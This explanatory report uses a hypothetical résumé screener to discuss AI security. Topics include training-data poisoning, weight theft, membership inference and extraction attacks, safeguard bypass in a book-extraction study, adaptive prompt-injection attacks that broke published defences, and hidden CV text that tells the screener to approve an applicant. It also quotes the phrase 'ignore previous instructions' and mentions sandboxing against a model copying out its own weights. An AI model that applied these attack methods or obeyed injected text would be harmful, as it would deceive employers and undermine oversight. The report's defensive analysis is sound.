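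I'd limit each agency to a fixed number of records per update rather than a percentage. A limit of 1% would allow 200 records in a set of 20,000 and 1,000 in a set of 100,000, so the agency could add more poisoned records as the firm's business grew. An agency that traded under several names could still get around a fixed limit.

Applicants can also affect the training data by hiding text in the résumés that the firm keeps for fine-tuning. The firm can reduce this risk by storing only the text that a recruiter would see on the page. ETSI also mentions limiting how often outsiders can use a programming interface, partly to stop an attacker from poisoning a model quickly.

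The screener can make a poisoned update worse over time, because its rankings affect who gets an interview and only people who get hired produce outcomes. If the March version ranks an agency's candidates too highly, employers will hire more of them, and the agency will supply more of the records for September. The better applicants who were ranked low leave no outcomes that could correct the mistake.

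Two precautions would help. The firm can keep a set of past applications that its own staff have checked and that later feedback can't change, then compare each new version of the screener with the old one on that set. It can also ask employers to interview a small random share of applicants regardless of score, which would provide outcomes from a sample that the screener didn't select. Employers may resist, since they probably bought the screener to reduce interviews.

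## How are weights and training data kept confidential, and can they be deleted?

The résumé screener's hiring records and weights can be exposed through theft or leakage. In theft, someone copies a file from a server, a backup or an engineer's laptop. In leakage, an outsider works out some of a file's contents from the scores and summaries that the screener produces, without access to the file itself. Encryption can stop a thief from reading a stolen disk, but it doesn't prevent leakage, because the screener has to give its users readable answers.

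prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), describes confidentiality attacks as exploiting a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, so copying weights from a disk seems to be a matter for conventional security. ETSI requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place for weights or training data that could be confidential, but doesn't specify what is proportionate. It also requires data custodians to ensure that a system's intended use is appropriate to the sensitivity of its training data.

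### Protecting the files

The most detailed public advice on protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The study concerns the most advanced models, which a thief could misuse for far less than they cost to train. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

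Keeping weights confidential starts with controlling who can access them. Booth and colleagues recommend giving most staff only indirect access to the model, but someone still has to manage the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access them. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to compute with them. *Confidential computing* is meant to protect them during computation. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read, then signs a hash of the program loaded there. A separate server releases the decryption key only if the hash matches one on a list of approved programs. A thief who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data.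 However, the isolated area doesn't protect the weights if the approved program has a flaw that reveals them, and the program's normal outputs can still leak information.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, although RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. They argued about another measure, a cap on how much data can leave a machine that holds weights. The time a thief needs is at least

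time = size of the weights ÷ permitted output rate.

If the screener has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, the file is 16 gigabytes. Ten thousand summaries a day, at a kilobyte each, come to 10 megabytes. If the firm capped traffic at ten times that, or 100 megabytes a day, stealing the file would take 160 days, giving the firm a fair chance of noticing. A cap would help a large commercial service less. Suppose the service produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each. A thief who could use all of that capacity would copy two terabytes of weights in under six days. This may partly explain why some experts found such caps very useful and others thought them ineffective.

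### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts its measures into five cumulative levels, each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; external security reviews |
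| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult; query limits for each account |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; output caps built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer failed one time in ten, two layers would both fail one time in a hundred, and four would all fail one time in ten thousand. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If an administrator can switch off three of four layers at once, those three count as one, which leaves two independent layers.

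The levels are benchmarks based on expert judgement, and RAND says they aren't meant as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Some developers' practices fall short of even SL2. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the preparation, such as building facilities and obtaining hardware, takes years, so a developer that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would already have to be working on it.

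In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the approach to the techniques and know-how behind a model, with five further levels. These are harder to guard than weights because someone can pass on a training technique in a short conversation, but can't pass on 16 gigabytes of weights that way.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns many of these measures into commitments for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, and developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The chairs who led the drafting of its security chapter say in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The supplier of the screener's language model could be one of them, but the firm that fine-tunes that model for recruitment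 almost certainly isn't.

For weights that they haven't released, signatories commit to:

- keeping a registry of every device and location that stores a copy
- setting alerts for copying to devices outside their management
- encrypting stored and transmitted weights with at least 256-bit security, and decrypting them only into temporary memory
- using confidential computing "as appropriate"
- checking at least every six months who and what has access
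- running background checks on staff who could read or change the weights.

They also commit to isolating models in sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out. If a model's involvement leads to a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, the developer must send the authorities an initial report within five days of learning of that involvement and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

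According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, each developer must name the attackers it intends to stop. This choice matters as much as the list of measures. A developer that names criminals and insiders is aiming for roughly RAND's security level 3 (SL3), and one that names foreign intelligence agencies needs SL4 or higher.

As reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for large-scale dangers, since an attacker could use the more capable public model instead, but less so for privacy, because the exempt model may have memorised personal data that the public one wasn't trained on.

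The underlying legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission, which can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Enforcement is still too recent to show much about how well developers protect their weights.

### How outputs leak

The three main confidentiality attacks all start with queries. *Membership inference* relies on the fact that training reduces the error on the training examples. The attacker takes a record (x, y) and guesses that it was among them if

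L(f(x, w), y) < τ,

where L is the error, f(x, w) is the model's answer and τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. Someone with an employer's account could upload an acquaintance's old application and check whether the score is suspiciously close to the recruiter's recorded decision. A correct guess would reveal that the acquaintance had applied for a job, perhaps while working for someone else.

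*Model inversion* is the recovery of sensitive details of the training data. With a language model, an attacker may only need to supply the start of a record and ask for the rest. NIST, quoting its own attack taxonomy, warns that "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". For example, an attacker who already has an applicant's name and employment history can more easily get the applicant's salary.

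In *model extraction*, the attacker collects answers to many inputs and fits an imitation g with weights v of its own:

minimise over v: Σᵢ L(g(xᵢ, v), f(xᵢ, w)).

The attacker trains the imitation in the ordinary way, using the victim model's answers in place of human labels. The imitation can be useful even if its weights, v, are very different from the victim's weights, w.

In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues measured how much memorised text commercial systems reproduce. They gave four systems the opening of a well-known book and repeatedly asked them to continue it. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 76.8% of the text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to get around any refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only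 after the team reworded the request to bypass its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after producing 4%.

These models date from 2025, and the percentages can't be used to rank them because the team used different settings for each system. A famous novel is close to a worst case, since copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. A résumé that appears once in the fine-tuning data should be much harder to extract, but the firm can't assume it is safe, particularly if training repeats the same 20,000 records several times.

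### Limits on queries and answers

Under control SC-07(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", NIST suggests testing for *seeding*, in which an attacker gets their own data into the model to help extract other people's data. For the screener, a tester could add a few invented applications to a copy of the fine-tuning data, retrain the model on it, and check whether real applications become easier to extract.

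NIST assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during development, when conventional security may prevent it. This looks optimistic for the screener, because its developers handle the complete hiring records. RAND lists training and research among the environments that need protection, and its experts regarded insiders as a significant risk.

ETSI requires developers who offer outsiders an API to have controls against attacks through it, and gives a limit on the query rate as an example. A firm that scores résumés would have to set its daily limit high enough for an employer who may upload 5,000 on a closing date. An attacker with the same limit could collect 100,000 scores in 20 days, or in four days with five accounts. The firm can also set a monthly limit below what the daily limit would allow, but this won't stop membership inference, which tests whether a person's data was used in training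 and may need only a few queries about that person.

An attacker learns less from each query when the answers contain less detail. For example, a much simpler screener that adds up ten weighted features and a constant has 11 unknown numbers, and an attacker can solve for all of them using the exact scores for 11 well-chosen inputs. If the attacker sees only "interview" or "reject", each answer provides at most one bit, so learning 11 numbers to 16 bits each would take at least 176 answers. Nobody could solve for billions of weights this way, but an attacker training an imitation of the model would also learn more per query from exact scores than from broad bands.

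Three bands might serve recruiters almost as well as a score out of 100. The written summary is a bigger problem, because it can carry far more information than a score and recruiters want the detail. Even response times can reveal something about a model's internal computations, so RAND includes constant response times at SL5.

The firm can also check summaries before anyone sees them and block those that repeat long passages from the fine-tuning records. This would catch exact copying but could miss a paraphrase. It also creates a new leak, because anyone who can get the screener to repeat a suspected passage learns from the block that the passage was in the data. The firm could reduce this risk by also blocking personal details that come from neither the uploaded résumé nor the job description, whether or not they match a record.

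### Differential privacy

Query limits and filters leave the memorised data in the weights, so they are no help once a thief has the file. *Differential privacy* limits what the weights can reveal about any one record in the first place. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes random choices. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

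P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker does with the model, including studying stolen weights.

The definition also limits membership inference. If an attacker wrongly accuses a share FPR of non-members, the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, TPR, satisfies

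TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 1% can identify at most about 7.4% of members. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so at the same false-alarm rate the limit exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee, although real attacks may identify far fewer than all members.

Developers usually obtain the guarantee by changing the training steps. They calculate the gradient for each example separately, shrink any that exceed a fixed length, sum them and add random noise. Shrinking the gradients limits how much one record can change the weights, and the noise hides what remains of its effect.

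Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). Its developers prompted the model with 50 tokens from training documents and detected no case in which it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma was much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy. It scored about 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against about 40% for Gemma 3 1B. On a set of difficult science questions, most with four options, VaultGemma scored about 26%, barely better than guessing, and Gemma 3 1B scored about 38%. The two models also differ in their training data and methods, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

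The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences has much weaker protection. If the screener's firm defined a record as one application, someone who had applied to five employers would be in the data five times, and the ε for that person could be five times as large. Grouping all of a person's applications into one record would be better. Noise also reduces accuracy more when there are few examples to average over, and 20,000 is few, so the firm would need to measure the loss before deciding whether the privacy was worth it.

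### Deletion

ETSI requires a developer or deployer that retires a model or system to involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The provision doesn't mention weights, but they can contain traces of the data, and a careful firm would delete them too. A separate provision requires secure disposal when an organisation transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model. This requirement is clear enough for a sale, but an organisation that shares ownership presumably wants to keep a copy.

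A practical way to delete files is to encrypt every copy from the start and later destroy the key. This makes even forgotten backups unreadable, unless someone kept a copy of the key or a decrypted file. The firm can use a registry of copies, like the one in the Code of Practice, to see where else to look for them.

Removing data from the weights is harder. If an applicant asks the firm to delete her application, erasing the file doesn't change a screener that has already learned from it. Retraining without the record removes its influence, whereas faster "unlearning" methods try to reduce it in the existing weights. The firm can make this easier by starting each half-yearly update from the supplier's original model, so that the next version learns nothing directly from the deleted application. If it updates the previous version instead, traces of the application can pass from update to update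 indefinitely.

Copies outside the firm may also survive. Employers that installed the screener on their own machines still have the old weights, and another developer may have fine-tuned a model from them. If the firm published the weights, it can't recall the downloads. RAND mentions at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A deletion record should therefore describe what the firm did and avoid promising that the data are gone.

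| Claim in the record | Can the firm truthfully certify it? |
|---|---|
| It deleted a named file from listed locations | Yes, with logs from each location |
| It destroyed the key to the encrypted backups | Yes, if it can account for every copy of the key |
| No other copy exists | No; it can certify only that it searched its registry and found none |
| The current version did not learn directly from the record | Yes, if it retrained from the supplier's model and has a complete training record |
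| An older version has forgotten the record | No; failed attempts to extract it show only that those attempts failed |
| Employers have deleted their copies | Only that they confirmed it |

The record also has to identify the deleted application without preserving it. Nobody can turn an ordinary hash back into a résumé, but someone with a copy of the same file can compute its hash, find the match, and learn that the person applied. A random reference number avoids this, as long as the firm also deletes the list that connects the numbers to names.

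## How can a model's resistance to attack be tested?

Tests of whether an applicant can fool the résumé screener have the same limitation as attempts to extract its training data. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but even a hundred failures could mean either that the model resists attack or that the testers weren't good enough to break it. Someone still has to decide whether to release the model based on these results.

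### Who tests, and when

ETSI requires each employer to test the screener before use, with the firm's support, even though the firm must already have tested the release. The second test is needed because an employer may connect the screener to a personnel database that the firm has never seen. ETSI recommends that the firm share its findings, since an employer with fifty staff would have little idea how to begin testing without them.

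It also recommends checking whether outputs give users "unintended influence over the system". For example, if other software acts on the screener's summaries, an applicant who can influence the wording of a summary may also be able to influence what that software does.

ETSI recommends retesting after "major" updates but doesn't define "major". A small edit to the scoring prompt could matter more than a round of fine-tuning, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether retesting is needed. ETSI also suggests giving deployers early access to new versions. An employer could then run the same past job applications through both versions and look into any large differences before switching.

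CEN-CENELEC devote about four pages of prEN 18282 to verification and testing. The headings cover the life-cycle events that trigger a test and five kinds of testing. For the screener, these might involve:

- *poisoning resistance*: counting how many false hiring outcomes it takes to shift the scores
- *adversarial testing*: altering résumés to get a wrong score
- *confidentiality testing*: trying to identify or reconstruct past applications
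- *model or algorithm exploitation*: looking for flaws such as an undeserved bonus for long résumés
- *composite and red-team testing*: combining several attacks, as a real intruder might. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission.

Only adversarial testing has its own subheadings, including one on what testers should assume the attacker knows. The clause on acceptance criteria, which would define a pass, is less than a page long.

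### What an assessor can check on paper

TS 104 216, ETSI's companion guide to assessing conformance, was still in development in January 2026, according to a techUK article on Wired-Gov.

ETSI has written a test method before, for its security standard on internet-connected consumer products. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explains that the standard targets elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. Germany's cybersecurity agency said the test method makes results comparable. That is plausible for passwords, since two competent testers who try the same default password on the same camera will get the same result.

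In a presentation on radio equipment, ETSI (2021) separated objective tests from those that involve human judgement. Its cybersecurity committee took the view that only objective tests give the clear pass or fail needed for legal certainty. A red team's attack on a learned model would not count as an objective test, because the result depends on the team's skill and patience.

An assessor working through EN 304 223 would need both kinds of evidence:

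| Requirement | What documents can show | What only a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | The policy exists and is easy to find | Whether anyone answers a report |
| Release hashes of model components | The firm published them | Whether they match the files |
| Log system and user actions | The settings and sample entries | Whether a staged attack appears in the log |
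| Test each release | A dated report with methods and results | Whether a more determined tester would have succeeded |
| Withstand adversarial attacks | Which defences the firm built | Whether a given attack gets through |

Two assessors could agree on the answers in the first three rows. In the last row, a test can prove that the system fails the requirement, but it can prove that the system meets the requirement only if somebody first narrows down which attacks count.

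An assessment can also go out of date. ETSI's TS 104 008, which the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS helped to write, sets out continuous auditing for AI systems. The institute's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes how the specification turns legal requirements into measurable criteria and replaces one-off audits with automated checks throughout a system's operation. Such checks suit a screener that changes twice a year, but they mostly repeat known attacks, so they are better at catching an old weakness that has returned than at finding a new one.

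### A formal definition of evasion

Researchers usually define evasion as a search for a small change with a large effect. Given an input x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ, w) ≠ f(x, w),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, ε is the largest size allowed and f(x, w) is the model's output. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) The limit is there to keep the right answer the same. If every pixel in a photograph of a stop sign changes only slightly, it is still a photograph of a stop sign, and a model that now reads it as a speed limit is wrong.

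CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition gives no figure for "small", so two laboratories could choose different limits and reach different verdicts on the same model. Their definition of model evasion is broader and doesn't require the change to be small.

A simple model shows why small changes can matter so much. Suppose it adds up 1,000 numerical features of an application, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1. If every change goes in the direction that raises the score, the total effect is

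1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

If a tester instead picks each direction at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is only

√1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03.

An applicant who is 0.5 points short of an interview could therefore get one by making a well-chosen change, while a tester could try millions of random changes without finding it. Random noise is a very weak test of a model's resistance to attack, though it is a reasonable test of whether the model handles a bad scan.

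The definition fits text less well. Testers cannot add 0.1 to a word, so they have to measure the size of an edit another way, such as by counting the words changed. Changing "has a licence" to "lacks a licence" is a one-word edit that should change the score, while adding a hidden paragraph of 200 words should have no effect. Testers who allowed only small edits would therefore count some correct behaviour as failure and miss the screener's most obvious weakness, its vulnerability to hidden text.

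### What the attacker knows

Testers also have to decide how much access and knowledge the attacker has. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can use them to calculate how changes to the input would affect the output. At the other two levels, both *black-box*, the attacker can only send inputs and sees either the model's numerical confidence in each possible answer or just the final answer.

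Tests can also vary how much the attacker knows about the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which covers models that operate websites, describes an *adaptive* attacker who knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights. This attacker can query the defended system for up to ten rounds and adjust the attack after each one. A non-adaptive attacker uses the same material every time.

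Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how a system works, and that only the key is secret. This assumption makes even more sense for AI defences. Former employees may know how the screener's filter works, its supplier may describe it in a brochure, and anyone who buys the same filter can practise attacking it. The firm can replace a stolen key in minutes, but it may need months to replace a defence that depends on secrecy.

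MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, was only a little harder to attack when its workings were secret. It runs a model twice, the second time with a different task, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. The researchers' automated attack succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, and in 95% with complete knowledge of it.

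Testing only against well-informed attackers with unlimited queries exaggerates what most applicants could do, because an ordinary applicant uploads one résumé, waits three weeks and never sees a score. However, anyone with an employer's account can see scores immediately, so an agency with one could work out what succeeds before its candidates apply. The firm would do best to test both cases and report the results separately, because an average would not show how well the model resists either kind of attacker.

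### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, selected 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injections and others *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to make a model produce something its developer forbids. Most of the original publications had reported attack success rates near zero. These rates usually came from tests that used a fixed list of known attacks, or general-purpose attack software that nobody had adapted to the defence.

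The team did adapt its attacks, using automated methods that try an attack, score the result and improve the next attempt. It also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks broke all 12 defences, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

- Two defences that add instructions or markings to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks. More than 95% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.
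- For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist known types of injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four separate detectors failed more than 90% of the time. The fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the team's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the hundreds of human participants collectively succeeded every time. A firm that relied only on attack software would therefore have missed almost a third of these weaknesses, but few firms can hire hundreds of people to test a résumé screener.

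These results don't show how much effort a real attack would take. The team assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and chose the method it expected to work best against each defence. It also gave the automated attacker the detectors' confidence scores, which many real attackers wouldn't see. The benchmarks differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the 12. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well target the screener most often.

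Later studies support the main finding, though their numbers vary. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a language model with 4 billion weights. The defences did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded in up to 50% of cases. The adaptive tests covered only 40 cases, selected because they were vulnerable, since running every attack on all 420 cases would have required too many resources. Even for such vulnerable cases, 20 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 66%.

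*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with an automated attacker, which made more than 20,000 attacks and revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that withstood the attacks used ordinary program code to check the model's answers before the user saw them, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily check an answer for a known password, but it would have much more trouble detecting that a summary is too flattering, so the screener's firm shouldn't expect the same result.

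Test results also depend on the attacker's model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used a series of increasingly capable models as attackers, up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the defending models' resistance fell as the attackers improved. In a smaller comparison on 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had also used, an existing attack tool succeeded in two, and the paper's adaptive attacker succeeded in six with a budget of 25 queries to the defending model. Both rates are far below those of 2025, which may be due to a stronger defending model, the small budget or both. Because attackers' models improve, the screener could pass a test in March and fail it in October even though its weights haven't changed.

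### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose each attack on the screener succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

For 300 attempts, the bound would let the firm say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of attempts would succeed.

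That may sound reassuring, but attackers can try more than once. At 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. If the firm wanted 95% confidence that 100 attempts would have no more than a 5% chance of a single success, it would need about 5,840 test attempts without a failure.

Even these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble the real attacks. Testers often write ten attacks and have software produce 30 versions of each. If all the versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the firm has effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

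Real attackers also choose their inputs, as in the example with 1,000 features, and they learn from failure. The attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* kept a database of strategies, and updating it during the tests made its attacks on later scenarios more likely to succeed.

Finally, attackers share what works. Random tests would probably miss a phrase that always gets an applicant an interview, just as they would miss a backdoor's trigger. Once someone finds the phrase and posts it on a careers forum, anyone can use it, so the average result over all possible phrases no longer matters.

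### Proofs for small changes

For some models, a developer can replace this search for attacks with a proof. The best-known method is *randomised smoothing*. Suppose the screener also had an image classifier that sorted scanned driving licences into "valid", "expired" and "unreadable". The system makes many copies of each scan, adds random noise to every pixel, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

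Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the second most common. No change to the scan can alter the system's answer if its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is less than

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Roughly speaking, the proof works because a small change to the scan only slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If one answer has a large lead in the original cloud, it must still lead in the shifted one.

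With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so

R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof covers every change within the radius, including attacks not yet invented, and it holds even if the attacker has the model's weights. But the radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a scan has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, an attacker who changed all the values equally could change each by only 0.0017, less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The proof also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the classifier already misreads a licence, it will keep misreading it.

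The developer still has to estimate p₁ by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the 95% lower bound on p₁ is about 0.997, which limits the radius to about 1.37 at this noise level. The statistics are sound here because the system, not the attacker, chooses the noise. More noise can extend the radius, but it makes the scans harder to classify. Running the classifier 1,000 times for each scan also takes a lot of computation.

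This method is hard to apply to the screener's main job because a résumé consists of words, and a distance of 0.64 between two résumés has no obvious meaning. Researchers have adapted the method to a limited number of replaced or deleted words, but a guarantee for five changed words doesn't cover a hidden paragraph. The summary is even harder to certify than the score because it can be worded acceptably in countless ways, so the firm has no fixed list of answers whose probabilities it could compare.

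### Acceptance thresholds

CEN-CENELEC intends prEN 18282 to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, even though some residual risk always remains. A threshold can still be objective if it describes a particular test, including the version of the system, what counts as a success, what the attacker knows, and how much time and how many queries the attacker gets. Without these details, "at most 1% of attacks succeed" means little, because the percentage depends on the attacker.

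A test works better if it counts whole attacks instead of single attempts. The firm could draw résumés at random from real applications and assign each to a tester who knows the defence. The tester would have one day and 200 queries per résumé. The screener fails a trial if the tester moves the application into a higher band at any point that day. The résumés are a random sample, so the statistics apply to them, and the tester is still free to behave like an attacker. Testers should work out their general strategies on other résumés first, so that the early trials aren't easier for the screener than the later ones.

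To be 95% confident that such an attack would work on no more than 5% of résumés, the firm needs 59 trials with no successful attack, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That would take one tester about three months, or half the time between updates. Automated attackers are cheaper, but people found weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues' software missed. The firm might use software for all 59 résumés and people for a few, but it should then claim the 5% limit only for the software's attacks.

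The threshold depends on the harm a successful attack would do, so the firm can tolerate more successful attacks where recruiters read every low-ranked application. The firm can reasonably demand that no attack succeeds in breaking a rule that ordinary code can enforce, such as never letting one applicant's file change another's score.

Repeated testing can undermine any threshold, because a model that should fail may eventually pass by luck. Suppose a firm tests up to 20 versions of a model, each of which has a 1% chance of failing on any given attack, and releases the first that resists 300 new attacks. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 63%. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one passed. Reusing the same 300 attacks would be worse, because developers could fix the failures those attacks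 exposed and leave similar ones.

A pass should also have an expiry date. The firm will test each half-yearly update, but it should retest even an unchanged screener when attackers gain access to a much stronger model.

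## How can a system be protected when its inputs may contain instructions?

Software that accepts text from strangers usually checks it before using it, a step called *input validation*. For example, a date field accepts only dates, and an upload page rejects files above a certain size. Free text is harder to check because an attack can consist entirely of ordinary characters.

Suppose recruiters can search the résumé screener's database by surname. The program builds a command in SQL, the usual language for database queries, by pasting in whatever the recruiter types:

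SELECT * FROM applications WHERE surname = '[typed text]'

If someone types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the first apostrophe ends the surname, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every application. This attack is called SQL injection. The firm could ban apostrophes, but that would also block searches for names like O'Brien.

Programmers solve the problem with a *parameterised query*. They send the database a command with a placeholder for the typed text (WHERE surname = ?), and the database works out the command's structure before it receives that text. The database then treats the text as a surname, whatever it contains. If someone types *x' OR 'a'='a*, the database searches for that exact surname and finds no match.

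*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares prompt injection with older attacks in which computers treated data as commands. It concludes that where engineers solved the problem, they did so by changing the structure of the system rather than by detecting attacks.

### Why a language model has no such gap

The screener's language model receives the firm's instructions and the applicant's résumé as one sequence of tokens. If the instructions are s₁ to sₘ and the résumé is r₁ to rₙ, the model calculates

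P(next token | s₁, …, sₘ, r₁, …, rₙ).

A model uses the same weights to process its developer's instructions and an input such as a résumé, so nothing in the calculation prevents text in the résumé from having the same effect as the instructions. Developers can put markers around the résumé and train the model to ignore any instructions between them, but this only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions.

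David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, made this argument in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. His example is also a CV with hidden text that tells a recruitment system to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter sees a normal page, but the software that extracts the text passes the hidden sentence to the model.

In a *confused deputy* attack, someone with few privileges tricks a program with more privileges into acting for them. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary program with this weakness, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix it in language models. If the remaining risk is too great for a system, he writes, that system may not be a good use for a language model. His argument applies to current models, and a future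 design might process instructions and data separately.

NIST is more optimistic about detection in its overlay outline. Under control SI-03(08), it suggests parsing inputs for system-level commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". Parsing can catch a database command in a form field because SQL has a fixed grammar, but it won't work for "this candidate exceeds every requirement", which could be an attack or an ordinary sentence from a reference letter.

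### Checks on inputs and outputs

NIST's outline lists "Information Input Validation" (SI-10) and "Information Output Filtering" (SI-15) among the controls it may include, but gives only their titles. A narrower version of SI-10 restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The screener's firm can't restrict the sources, because anyone may apply for a job, but it can restrict the formats. It could turn each page into an image and read the text back from the image, so the model gets roughly what a recruiter would see. This would remove most hidden text, but an applicant could still put a visible instruction on a late page that a recruiter may not read.

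Blocking known phrases is even weaker. David C warns that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a filter for "ignore previous instructions" stops only attacks that use that wording. It would also wrongly block the résumé of a security engineer who describes her work on such attacks.

Output filtering could use ordinary code to check that the score is a whole number from 0 to 100 and that the summary contains no web addresses. This would catch a model that printed its system prompt instead of a score. But if hidden text raised a score from 40 to 95, the result would pass both checks.

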